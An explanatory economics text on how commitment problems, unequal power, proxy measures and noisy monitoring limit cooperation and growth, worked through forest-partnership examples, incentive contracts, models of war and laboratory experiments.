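The simplest test is whether the tempted party would still defect if promised everything that first-best investment can earn. In the lending example, that is 100 per period. With δ = 0.6, this stream is worth 250, more than the 200 that a borrower could keep by defaulting on the best loan. The lender can therefore reach that loan by building up the borrower's reward, and loans fall short of it only temporarily. With δ = 0.4, the stream is worth only 167, so no division of the gains makes the best loan safe, and loans stay at 64 however long the relationship lasts.

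The party whose reward is delayed must be willing to wait. Ray, Marcet and Marimon, and Thomas and Worrall in their 2010 paper assume that both sides discount the future equally, so postponing a payment causes no loss in itself. Aguiar and Amador relax this assumption. The citizens in the right-hand column of their example value the future slightly less than the lenders do, by about 1 percent per year if a term lasts five years. Each delay in spending hurts the citizens a little more than it helps the lenders, so the plan stops paying down debt before the first-best is safe from defection. If capital earns a third of output, a permanent tax of 14 percent keeps output about 7 percent below the first-best.

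A short-sighted government doesn't have the same effect. A party in power gives extra weight to the present term, but it weighs two distant terms against each other as the citizens do, since it is equally likely to govern in either. It will therefore agree to a plan that rewards restraint later, and successive governments can build up those rewards until the first-best is safe from defection. Aguiar and Amador's proof covers any finite θ, but not a ruler who cares nothing about what happens after losing power.

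## How does the division of the gains affect growth?

Both partners in the linear forest took the same share of the timber, but one might have the bargaining power to insist on more. A partner's share is also their reason not to raid the forest, so the way the partners divide the timber affects how much they can safely leave to grow.

According to Proposition 2.1 in Benhabib and Rustichini's 1996 article, when the incentive constraint rules out the first-best, the safe plan with the fastest growth treats both partners equally. Bénabou describes the result the same way, writing that the fastest-growing equilibrium gives all players equal utility.

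To see why, suppose the two partners take shares L1 and L2 of output. If the first partner raids the forest, they get hold of

L1 + (1 − L1 − L2),

which is their own allowance plus all the timber that the partners meant to leave standing. The second part is the same whoever raids. But the partner with the smaller allowance gives up less by raiding, so that partner is the first to be tempted. For any given amount that the partners take together, an equal division makes the smaller allowance as large as possible.

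Suppose that the partners in the original example divide the timber 45 to 55 and keep their shares constant. Solving the incentive constraint again for the poorer partner gives allowances of 350 and 428 tonnes, compared with 349 each under equal division. The poorer partner's allowance hardly changes, so almost all of the richer partner's extra timber comes out of investment. The forest then shrinks by 27 percent per period instead of staying about the same size.

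The richer partner still prefers this plan, which is worth 7 percent more consumption to them than the equal second-best, while the poorer partner loses 12 percent. We therefore can't expect a partner with a strong bargaining position to accept equal shares for the sake of growth. In Delgado-Vega and Lee's model, unequal shares sometimes led to a larger total to divide, so equality doesn't produce the most growth in every model.

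### How much inequality can growth survive?

In their 1991 working paper, Benhabib and Rustichini examine inequality in the model they used for penance after a raid, where benefit equals consumption. The forest is again worth growing only to 1,000 tonnes, but each tonne left standing now grows to a tonnes rather than 3. They look for the best safe plan when the partners' welfare counts equally, and again when one partner's welfare counts for more. If the first-best involves growth, so that δa is above 1, they find three cases:

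- If δa is below 2 − δ, the forest cannot grow under either weighting.
- If δa is between 2 − δ and 2, it can grow with equal weights but not with unequal ones.
- If δa is above 2, it can grow with either.

The middle case cannot be quite right. If δ = 0.8 and a = 2, a forest of 1,000 tonnes grows to 2,000, and the partners can share 1,000 tonnes every period. Equal allowances of 500 tonnes are worth 2,500 in total to each partner, while grabbing everything gives each of them 1,000. The equal plan is safe from defection, and it remains available when one partner's welfare counts for more. Both partners do better under it than by grabbing everything, so no weighting can make grabbing the best plan.

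We can find the real limit on inequality by asking how small an allowance c the poorer partner will accept. A raid gives them c and the 1,000 standing tonnes as well, but no later allowances. They stay if

c/(1 − δ) ≥ c + 1,000, or equivalently c ≥ 1,000 × (1 − δ)/δ.

With δ = 0.8, this minimum is 250 tonnes, however much the other partner gets. The table gives the minimum for different growth factors. It is slightly higher in the last row because a raider does better by leaving 1,000 tonnes for the scramble.

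| Each tonne left standing grows to | Timber to share per period | Poorer partner's minimum | Minimum share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 tonnes | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 2 tonnes | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| 2.5 tonnes | 1,500 | 250 | 17% |
| 3 tonnes | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |

Growth requires enough timber to give both partners their minimum. A productive forest can provide this and still leave a large surplus, which the partners can divide as unequally as they like. In the first row there is no surplus, so any inequality makes the plan unsafe. Benhabib and Rustichini expect the boundaries to be less sharp when the benefit of an extra tonne falls as consumption rises.

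### Income and power

In the forest, both partners are equally good at raiding. Bénabou drops this assumption in his growing version of the prisoner's dilemma and concludes that growth depends on the gap between a group's income and its power, not on income inequality itself.

Two groups share an economy with a capital stock k. If both cooperate, they save the fraction s, which grows by a factor r, and divide the rest in fixed proportions. A group that deviates can also seize a fraction g of the savings. In the next period both groups fight over what is left and consume it all. Let α be a group's normal share of income and w the share it would win in the fight. If everything it seizes comes out of savings, cooperation is safe when

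(1 − s)^(1−e) ÷ [1 − δ(rs)^(1−e)] ≥ [1 − s + s(g/α)]^(1−e) + δ[rs(1 − g)(w/α)]^(1−e).

The left side is the value of cooperating forever. The right side is the value of deviating, which rises with the ratios g/α and w/α. A group is therefore dangerous if it can take much more by force than it normally receives.

We use Bénabou's parameters again (r = 3, δ = 0.4 and e = 0.25), with a saving rate of one half and a capital stock of 1,000 tonnes, so the groups consume 500 tonnes and save 500 each period.

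| Income shares | Shares won in a fight | Tonnes each group can seize | Who gains by deviating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 150 and 150 | Neither |
| 40 and 60 | 50 and 50 | 150 and 150 | The poorer group, by 7% |
| 40 and 60 | 40 and 60 | 120 and 180 | Neither |
| 50 and 50 | 40 and 60 | 120 and 180 | The stronger group, by 3% |

In the third row, unequal incomes are safe because power is unequal to the same degree. In the last row, equal incomes are unsafe because one group is too strong to be satisfied with half.

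Bénabou points out that the rich may gain by giving up part of their income. In the second row, growth becomes safe if the richer group permanently reduces its share from 60 to about 53 percent. That share of a growing economy is worth as much to the group as consuming 755 tonnes at once, whereas a fight would give it 500 tonnes. The richer partner in the forest had no such reason to give up part of its share, because the partners could make an unequal division safe by investing less. Here the saving rate is fixed, so cooperation breaks down completely unless the richer group accepts a smaller share.

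There is some evidence that inequality slows growth. In a survey of 23 studies, Bénabou found that countries whose inequality was one standard deviation lower typically grew by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more per year. South Korea and the Philippines had similar average incomes in the early 1960s, but income was much more unequal in the Philippines. Over the next quarter century, the Philippines grew by about 2 percent per year and South Korea by about 6. This evidence only weakly supports the model, because inequality can also slow growth by keeping poor people from borrowing to invest, and because the model's crucial variable, what each group could win in a fight that does not take place, is very hard to measure.

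### Why not pay the tempted party to agree?

If growth increases the total gains, the partners should be able to compensate anyone who would otherwise block it. Similarly, war destroys resources, so there is always some peaceful division that both states would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considered why two states might fight anyway, even if they agree about who is likely to win.

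In one of Fearon's explanations for war, one state expects to become stronger. It would like to promise the other a generous share for ever, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and the other will give in because fighting has become less attractive. The declining state foresees this. If even an offer of everything today would not make up for the poor terms it will have to accept later, it fights while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept, not a later attack.

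The same problem can prevent growth without any fighting. In this example, two partners harvest 100 tonnes a year, have a discount factor of 0.9 and value every tonne equally. A road across the first partner's land would raise the harvest to 110 tonnes from next year on. It would also give the first partner control over access to the forest, raising their chance of winning a fight from 30 to 70 percent. A fight destroys a fifth of all harvests from then on, and the winner gets the rest. Both partners must agree to build the road.

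Without the road, all harvests together are worth 1,000 tonnes today. The second partner can secure 70 percent of 800 tonnes by fighting, which is 560, and so will not accept a deal worth less. With the road, harvests from next year on are worth 1,100 tonnes at that time. The first partner could then secure 70 percent of 880 tonnes, or 616, by fighting, and cannot credibly promise to accept less. This leaves at most 484 for the second partner. The best credible offer is therefore the whole of this year's harvest and 484 tonnes next year:

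100 + 0.9 × 484 = 535.6.

This is less than 560, so the second partner refuses. The road would have added 90 tonnes to the joint value of the forest, and an enforceable contract could have made both partners better off. Without such a contract, they will turn down any road that adds less than about 16 percent to the harvest.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for such failures when the amount to divide is constant. Let B be the present value of everything there is to divide, and let M1(t) and M2(t) be what the two sides can secure by force at time t. A peaceful agreement is impossible if

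δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

The left side measures how much stronger the rising party becomes in one period, and the right side is what the parties save by not fighting. If the road left the harvest at 100 tonnes, the left side would be 0.9 × 560 − 240 = 264 and the right side 200, so no agreement would be possible. Powell (2004) found the same basic problem in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states.

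The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose that the first partner's chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points per year for four years. Even with a constant harvest, the second partner could take the whole harvest for four years and about 33 tonnes per year after that. This is worth 560 tonnes to the second partner, and the first partner would never do better by fighting. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid shifts in economic power as exceedingly rare. If that is right, ordinary growth will seldom cause a war in this way, but a single project such as a road or a dam can still shift power abruptly between two partners.

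### Holding out for better terms

Partners who can enforce an agreement may still take a long time to reach one. Fearon points out in his 1998 article on bargaining and enforcement that patient parties are easier to hold to an agreement, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms because they expect to live with them for longer.

Suppose a forest yields 100 tonnes per period and two partners must choose between a plan that gives the first partner 60 tonnes and the second 40, and a plan that does the reverse. Neither partner gets anything until one accepts the smaller share. If both accept it at once, they toss a coin to choose the plan. Under either plan, a partner who later defects gets 100 tonnes once and nothing afterwards, so the partner with 40 tonnes will keep to the agreement if δ is at least 0.6.

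In the symmetric equilibrium, each partner gives in with the same probability every period, set so that giving in and waiting are equally attractive. This gives the following results:

| Discount factor | Average number of periods lost | Loss compared with immediate agreement |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 24 | 20% |

More patient partners lose a larger part of the gains from cooperation, even though each lost period matters less to them. If δ were between 0.5 and 0.6, an equal split would be safe, but neither of these plans would be. Partners who can enforce only nearly equal terms have little to gain by holding out for a larger share.

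They could avoid the delay by tossing a coin at the start, but the loser would have to accept the result. Powell makes the same argument about disputes over things that cannot be divided. Both sides would prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds, since the lottery destroys nothing, but the loser may then decide to fight.

A negotiator may also move slowly because each concession strengthens the other side. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel analysed this in a 2004 article on gradualism in bargaining, in which a party's payoff from ending the negotiations depends on the concessions made so far. For example, suppose two partners are dividing 100 tonnes, and each demands 80 and offers the other 20. Either can call in an arbitrator, who splits the difference between their positions, but each partner then loses 5 tonnes. Both expect to settle on 50 eventually, and we ignore discounting.

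If the first partner offers 50 tonnes immediately, the arbitrator would give the second partner 65, halfway between the offer and the demand of 80. The second partner would lose 5 tonnes to arbitration and keep 60, so it would call the arbitrator instead of settling. The first partner can safely concede only 10 tonnes at first, because arbitration would then leave the second partner with exactly 50. The second can then concede 20, the first another 20, and the second the last 10. If each partner lost only 1 tonne to arbitration, they would need sixteen steps instead of four, because even a small concession would make it worth calling the arbitrator.

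Territory can have the same effect if holding more of it makes a state stronger. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which one state repeatedly demands a little more, and the other gives in because each demand is just small enough to be better than war. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, δ is 0.9 and a war costs the threatened state one year's output of the whole territory. In the model, the first state then demands another 1% of the territory every year. The threatened state never fights, but it is no better off than if it had fought at the start. It may fight instead if a single concession, such as control of a mountain pass, would give the other side a large military advantage. Powell calculates that when war destroys a fifth of the gains, patient states are sure to fight over such a concession only if it shifts the chance of winning by at least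 25 percentage points.

### What payments and ownership can repair

An immediate payment can solve the problem with the road, because the second partner doesn't have to trust a promise about the future. The best credible offer was 24.4 tonnes too low, so the second partner can agree if the first hands over 25 tonnes from storage before the work begins. Powell's condition excludes this possibility by assuming that a party can give away no more than the current period's income. A poor partner may have nothing beyond that income to offer, and a lender would need some assurance of repayment.

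The partners can also limit the shift in power. If they controlled the road jointly, so that the first partner's chance of winning rose to only 65 percent, the best credible offer would be worth 575 tonnes and the second partner would accept it. The arrangement must prevent the first partner from taking over the road in practice, so naming two owners in a document is not enough if one of them can still close the gate.

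Land reform could work in a similar way for Bénabou's two groups. The richer group may be unable to commit to a yearly transfer, but a gift of land can raise the poorer group's income permanently if the richer group can't take it back. The gift helps less if the land also makes the poorer group stronger in a fight, because its effect depends on income relative to power. Discussing another class of models, Bénabou asks why very unequal countries such as Brazil and South Africa don't regularly carry out one-time redistributions if these are so beneficial. Part of the answer may be that such transfers are hard to make credible and final.

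In the forest, joint ownership causes the problem. If the partners could divide the trees and each guard their own half, each would choose first-best growth without any agreement. Benhabib and Rustichini suggest a related extension in which players can move resources into an activity that is safe from seizure but earns a lower return.

The partners in the original example would be as well off with separate forests as under the second-best if each tonne left standing grew to 3.278 tonnes instead of 3.3. The separate forests would then grow by 13.5 percent per period, while the shared forest does not grow at all. But if fences and guards reduced the growth factor by more than about 0.7 percent, the partners would rather keep sharing the forest.

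## What goes wrong when an agreement is tied to a measure?

The partners in the forest could always see how much timber there was and who had taken it. But many real agreements depend on a measure that stands in for what the parties care about, such as a company's earnings, a market price or the number of trees planted. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). A more familiar version of this observation, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

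*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from Hanoi under French rule. Officials who wanted fewer rats paid a bounty for every tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so they would breed and supply more tails.

A plan for growth can fail in a similar way, because people may behave differently once the plan relies on their behavior. This is only an analogy, and Goodhart's term does not appear in the growth models. The analogy also covers several different problems, since an agreement can change how much someone gains by breaking it, reward the wrong work, or rest on a noisy signal that triggers undeserved punishments.

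### A plan that changes the behavior it relies on

Suppose the partners in the original linear forest have each taken 350 of every 1,000 tonnes for many periods, so the forest has shrunk by about 1 percent per period. An adviser studies their records and correctly finds that each tonne left standing grows to 3.3 tonnes and that neither partner has ever raided the forest. The adviser calculates that the partners would do best by each taking 326 of every 1,000 tonnes, which would make the forest grow by 15 percent per period, and they adopt this plan.

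Under the old plan, the partners left so little timber standing that raiding the forest was worth slightly less than staying, so nobody raided it. The new plan leaves enough timber to make raiding worth slightly more than staying.

In 1976 Robert Lucas made a similar, general argument about economic policy, now known as the Lucas critique. Forecasters predicted the effects of new policies from how people had behaved under past ones. But people had chosen that behavior with the old policies in mind, so a new policy could change it. The remedy is to model how people choose under each policy. An adviser who worked out the value of a raid under every possible plan would have recommended 349 tonnes, the second-best.

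Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that governments have a related problem with their own promises. A government may want to announce that it will never protect a certain flood plain, so that nobody builds there. But once people have built houses there, it will prefer to protect them. People foresee this and build. Such a plan is time-inconsistent, which means that whoever made it will later want to abandon it even if nothing unexpected has happened. The investor's plan in Marcet and Marimon's model is also time-inconsistent, because the investor would like to cancel the manager's raises once the manager is no longer tempted to leave.

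The comparison with the forest is looser, because the partners as a group never want to abandon the first-best. It remains the best joint plan at every date, though each partner wants to break it alone.

The problem resembles Goodhart's law even less, because the partners know exactly how much timber they have and what it is worth to them. A better survey would not make a raid less attractive, whereas the officials in Hanoi could have improved their measure by asking for the whole rat instead of only its tail.

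### Paying for the wrong work

Now suppose that one partner tends the forest and the other pays for the work. There are two tasks, planting trees and clearing dead wood that could catch fire. Each unit of effort adds 3 to the value of the forest if it goes into planting and 4 if it goes into clearing. Effort of a1 on planting and a2 on clearing costs the worker

½a1² + ½a2².

The best plan is 3 units of planting and 4 of clearing. This adds 25 to the value of the forest at a cost of 12.5, so the partners gain 12.5 together.

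No court can verify how much value the worker has added, but it can enforce a bonus b for each point on some measure. If planting raises the measure by g1 points per unit of effort and clearing raises it by g2, the worker chooses

a1 = b × g1 and a2 = b × g2.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, shows how to find the bonus that maximizes the joint gain. Here it is

b = (3g1 + 4g2)/(g1² + g2²).

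We can draw the effects of effort on value, (3, 4), and on the measure, (g1, g2), as two arrows. If θ is the angle between them, the best bonus achieves a fraction cos²θ of the possible gain. The arrows' lengths don't affect this fraction, because a smaller bonus can make up for a measure that responds strongly to everything.

| Measure | Points per unit of planting | Points per unit of clearing | Best bonus | Planting | Clearing | Share of possible gain |
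|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seedlings planted | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 36% |
| Inspector's score | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| Insurer's valuation | 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

If the contract counts only seedlings, the worker plants the right number and clears nothing. A larger bonus would make the outcome worse. Above 6 per seedling, the partners are worse off than with no bonus, because the extra planting costs more than it adds.

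The idea that pay for one task can distort effort on others comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). George Baker's 1992 model reaches a similar result with a single task. The worker knows that effort will raise both the measure and the true value on some days, and mainly one of them on others. The effect on the measure, relative to the effect on value, varies from day to day with an average of 1 and a variance of v. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1993) gives the best bonus as 1/(1 + v) of the value of a success, which achieves the same fraction of the possible gain. This is the cosine formula with each day treated as a separate task.

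A measure can be highly correlated with the true value and still be unsafe to tie payment to. Gibbons points out that a division's earnings and the firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both. Paying managers for earnings would still encourage them to neglect the long run. In the forest, a wet year might increase both the number of surviving seedlings and the total value of the trees, even if nobody cleared any dead wood.

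Baker and colleagues describe how division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. The managers produced steady earnings growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services in advance. At Sears, mechanics whose pay depended on the profit from repairs talked customers into repairs they did not need. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

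David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them, and we can compare each with Baker's model:

- Regressional: the measure differs somewhat from the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for the difference. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Baker's problem remains even if luck plays no part in the score.
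- Extremal: the measure and the goal are related differently at extreme values. In the two-task example, each unit of effort has the same effects at every level.
- Causal: the measure and the goal move together, but changing one may not change the other. The wet year is an example.
- Adversarial: people game the measure for their own ends. This is the closest match, because the worker knows which efforts the contract rewards and chooses accordingly.

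In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, which describes how likely very large gaps are. Harm is more likely if the distribution has a long tail.

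### When a better measure destroys trust

An employer who can see the true value of the work can promise a bonus for it, even if no court can verify that value. The employer keeps this promise, called a relational contract, only if the future relationship is worth more than the bonus. Baker and colleagues show that a good measure can make such a promise impossible to believe.

Suppose that a success is worth 1 to the employer. Let G be the largest joint gain the two can achieve per period, before subtracting what the worker could earn elsewhere, and let m be the fraction of G that a court-enforced bonus on the measure would achieve by itself. The employer also promises a bonus b for each success. This leaves an incentive of 1 − b for the measure to provide, and the loss from relying on it is proportional to the square of that incentive. With both bonuses the gain is

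G × [1 − (1 − b)² × (1 − m)].

If the employer breaks the promise, the worker will never trust it again but will still accept a contract based on the measure. The gain is then Gm. The employer sets the worker's salary so as to keep the whole gain beyond what the worker could earn elsewhere, so a breach costs the employer the difference,

G × (1 − m) × (2b − b²),

in every later period. At an interest rate of r per period, 1 per period for ever is worth 1/r today. The employer therefore keeps the promise if

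G × (1 − m) × (2b − b²)/r ≥ b, or equivalently G × (1 − m) × (2 − b) ≥ r.

As b approaches zero, the left side approaches 2G(1 − m). Even a tiny bonus is therefore credible only if

1 − m > r/(2G).

The measure must miss a large enough part of the gain. Otherwise, the worker knows that the employer can do well without the worker's trust.

This derivation assumes that the employer could make a profit with the measure alone. If not, breaking the promise ends the business, and a slightly better measure makes the relationship more valuable without giving the employer a profitable alternative to keeping the promise. The table below uses the parameters of one of Baker and colleagues' examples, multiplied by 100 so that a success is worth 100. The interest rate is 8 percent, G is 8.33 and the worker could earn 2 elsewhere. The profits are new calculations.

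| Share of the gain the measure achieves alone | Bonus based on trust | Bonus based on the measure | Employer's profit per period |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No measure | 69 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 24% | 74 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 33% | 56 | 15 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 8 | 46 | 2.8 |
| 52% | 0 | 52 | 2.3 |
| 67% | 0 | 67 | 3.6 |
| 91% | 0 | 91 | 5.6 |

A better measure supports a larger promise until it achieves 24 percent of the possible gain. Beyond that, the employer can run a profitable business even after breaking its promise, so the credible promise shrinks until it disappears at 52 percent. At that point the employer earns less than half as much as it would with no measure. The measure has to achieve about 91 percent of the possible gain before the employer is as well off as it was without one.

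In the published version, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) stress that this can happen even to a relational contract that would otherwise achieve the first-best. In the example, with an interest rate of 6 percent, trust alone achieves the full profit of 6.3. Adding a measure that by itself achieves 64 percent of the gain destroys that trust and leaves the employer with a profit of 3.3.

The two sides could agree to ignore the measure while trust lasts, but this wouldn't help, because the employer could still use it after a breach. The driftwood in the forest had the same effect, since it gave a raider an income after the trees were gone. Both sides could gain if a breach also made the measure unusable. Baker and colleagues suggest that this sometimes happens, because contracts based on a measure also need some trust. Workers paid by the piece, for example, have to believe that the firm won't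 cut the rate as soon as they speed up.

### Punishment for bad luck

In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel whose members can see the market price but not how much the others sell. A low price may mean that a member sold too much or that demand was weak. The firms respond to a low price by competing hard for a while before they cooperate again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war is caused by weak demand. The firms know this, but if they ignored low prices, cheating would become profitable.

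We can work out the cost in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 6, −1 and 0. Suppose that these are now average payoffs and that the players cannot see each other's moves. They see only a public signal, which is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one of them defects. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 and raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.4. To deter it, a bad signal must cost each player 2/0.4 = 5 in future payoffs. But when both cooperate, 10 percent of rounds still produce a bad signal, so the punishments cost each player 0.5 per round. The average payoff is therefore

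4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.5.

The discount factor δ doesn't appear in this formula. Patient players can use shorter or rarer punishments because they give more weight to each lost round of cooperation relative to today's gain from defecting. But their total loss after a bad signal must still be 5. Patience matters only because it makes such a large punishment possible, which requires a δ of at least 0.59, compared with 1/3 under perfect information.

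*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a partnership in which no equilibrium comes close to efficiency, however patient the partners are. In each period, two partners secretly choose efforts a1 and a2, and their project succeeds with probability a1 + a2, up to a maximum of 1. A partner who makes effort a gets a payoff of 1 − qa² if the project succeeds and −qa² if it fails.

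We use q = 2.8, the value in their diagram. A partner who thinks only of their own payoff in the current period chooses an effort of 1/(2q), or 0.179. The efficient effort is twice as large, because it takes the other partner's benefit into account. To get either of them to work harder than 0.179, the partners have to make failure costly. At an effort of a, a little more effort costs 2qa per unit and brings the partner who makes it only 1, so a failure must cost each partner 2qa − 1 in future payoffs. But failures happen with probability 1 − 2a even if both keep to the plan. If both partners make the same effort, the average payoff to each is then at most

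2a − qa² − (1 − 2a)(2qa − 1) = 1 − 2qa + 3qa².

| Effort by each partner | Chance of success | Payoff before punishments | Cost of punishments | Average payoff |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.179 (no cooperation) | 36% | 0.268 | 0 | 0.268 |
| 0.357 (efficient) | 71% | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0.071 |
| 0.500 | 100% | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

If the partners aim for the efficient effort, the necessary punishments leave them far worse off than if they had never cooperated. Their best plan is to work harder than is efficient. If each makes an effort of 0.5, the project always succeeds, so a failure proves that somebody has shirked. They can then threaten to stop cooperating forever after a failure without ever having to do it. The partners in the forest accept a similar inefficiency when they cut too much to weaken the temptation to raid it.

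This plan is an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.982. Radner and colleagues prove that for any δ below 1, however close to 1, the two partners' average payoff cannot exceed 0.30 in any equilibrium, compared with 0.357 under the efficient plan. For q between about 2.79 and 3, every efficient division gives the partners a larger total payoff than any equilibrium.

The limit disappears if the partners don't discount the future at all. *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting* (Radner, 1986) showed that they can then sustain efficient efforts. The result therefore changes abruptly at a discount factor of exactly 1, because the limit still applies just below that level.

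### When the signal shows who cheated

The partners have to punish each other after a failure because they cannot tell from it who shirked. If either reduces their effort by 0.1, the chance of success falls by the same amount. The punishment therefore has to destroy some of their future gains, and the innocent partner loses as much as the guilty one. Radner and colleagues contrast this with an employer and a worker when only the worker's effort is hidden. The worker's rewards can then come out of the employer's share and the penalties can go back to the employer, so neither has to lose anything overall.

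*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) shows that the folk theorem can hold for sufficiently patient players even when they cannot see each other's actions. The main condition is that there are suitable plans under which no deviation by one player changes the probabilities of the public outcomes in the same way as a deviation by another.

Suppose the prisoner's dilemma now has two kinds of bad signal, one pointing to each player. If both cooperate, each kind appears with probability 0.05. Defecting raises the probability of the signal that points to the defector to 0.45 and leaves the other unchanged. False alarms are as common as before, and defecting is no more likely to produce a bad signal than before, but the player the signal points to can now pay the other 5. Defecting raises a player's expected payment by 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is enough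 to deter it. When both cooperate, each pays and receives 0.25 per round on average, so the average payoff returns to 4. The players will make these payments if refusing would end cooperation and δ is at least 0.56.

The signal also has to be public, so that both players agree about who must pay. If each sees a different signal, an innocent player may not know that the other expects a payment. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, show that a version of the folk theorem still holds when the players' private signals are almost the same.

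### Which of these problems can hold growth down alone?

The temptation to raid can keep growth below the best possible even when measurement is not a problem, as it did in the linear forest, but only if the partners are not patient enough.

A bad measure can also limit growth, but only if the partners have nothing better to base their agreement on. If nobody can observe what clearing dead wood is worth, the seedling contract keeps the value added to the forest at 36 percent of the first-best amount, even with a perfect court and endless patience. If both can observe it, a patient partner can promise a bonus for the clearing as well. A good measure can destroy trust in that promise only if the employer is already tempted to break it, so crowding-out can only worsen a commitment problem that already exists.

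Noise can keep growth low however patient the partners are, though growth is again a poor guide to their welfare. In the example with q = 2.8, overwork makes the project succeed in every period, compared with 71 percent of the time under the efficient plan. If each success added a tree to a forest, the forest would grow faster, but the partners would be worse off. When effort is more burdensome, growth is slower than under the efficient plan. With q = 3.2, even very patient partners can do no better on average than if they did not cooperate, and their project succeeds 31 percent of the time, half as often as under the efficient plan.

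In Radner and colleagues' model, the partners start afresh in every period, so we can only infer what would happen with a stock that carries over. But two partners who find timber missing after a storm have the same difficulty if they cannot tell whether the wind or one of them took it. If they counted the carts leaving each partner's side of the forest, they could settle a suspected theft with a payment and leave the remaining trees standing.

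## Do people and firms behave as the models predict?

The second-best is the most that self-interested partners can achieve without outside enforcement, but real partners may do better or worse. They may cooperate because they like to, even when they would gain more by defecting. They may also fail to find the best safe plan, or not trust each other enough to follow it. In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs, so they can calculate the first-best and compare it with what people do. Real firms have much more at stake, but researchers have to estimate what each party could have gained by defecting.

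### Starting small

In *Building rational cooperation* (2006), Andreoni and Samuelson tested whether people cooperate more when a relationship starts with small stakes. They had 110 University of Wisconsin undergraduates play a two-round prisoner's dilemma. In a round with stake x, each player either took x points or gave the other player 3x. The stakes for the two rounds always added up to 10 points, but the computer varied the split. Each student played 20 games, each with a different anonymous partner.

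Selfish players would never give anything, because both know which round is the last. Each pair would then earn 20 points in total, compared with 60 if both always gave.

| Share of the stakes in the second round | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the second round | Average points per pair |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
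| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

The students cooperated more than the theory of selfish players predicts. When both rounds had something at stake, they cooperated 44 percent of the time in the first round and 20 percent in the second. Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that pairs earn the most when the stake in the second round is one and a half to two times the stake in the first.

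However, starting small with the best split in the table earned pairs only 5 percent more than equal stakes did, and in both cases they achieved less than a third of the possible gain from cooperation. Both players cooperated in the first round in 232 games, but they both cooperated again in the second round in only 26 of these. A longer game would have given them more to lose by defecting.

Students cooperated less when more was at stake. In the second round, 38 percent cooperated when the stake was 1 point and 8 percent when it was 9. In the linear forest model, the size of the stock doesn't affect whether a plan is safe. If people generally become less cooperative as the amounts grow, a growing stock is harder to protect than the model implies. But a point was worth only 2 or 6 cents, and the first round also influenced the second, so this is weak evidence about large stakes.

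In a 2019 article with Michael Kuhn, Andreoni and Samuelson let players choose the split themselves. Players learned to start small and gained more from doing so than players who had the same split imposed on them.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, studied a slower build-up in groups. In each of 12 periods, every member chose whether to contribute a fixed amount to a project that paid off only if everyone contributed. The stakes were the same for all groups in the last six periods, but the groups reached them in different ways:

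| Stakes in the first six periods | Groups in which everyone contributed in the last period |
|---|---:|
| High from the start | 16.7% |
| Low, followed by a sudden jump | 33.3% |
| Rising step by step | 61.1% |

The game in this experiment contains no commitment problem, so the result supports gradual growth less strongly than it seems to. A member who expects all the others to contribute earns more by contributing than by defecting, so groups fail only when their members doubt each other. The experiment therefore shows how partners might come to follow a plan that is already safe from defection. It doesn't show how they could remove the incentive to defect from a plan that isn't.

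The trust was also fragile. When Ye and colleagues mixed the participants into new groups, those who had experienced rising stakes were at first 12 percentage points more likely to contribute than the others, but they became less willing to when their new partners didn't contribute.

In both experiments, the stakes rose on a schedule regardless of what the players did, so the experiments can show how rising stakes affect cooperation, but not whether cooperation produces growth.

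### Investing without property rights

In *Investing to cooperate* (Benoît, Galbiati and Henry, 2017), one player had 11 tokens and could invest 0, 1, 6 or 11 of them before a repeated game began. A larger investment raised the chance of a prize in every later round, but not the size of the prize. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.85, which served as the discount factor.

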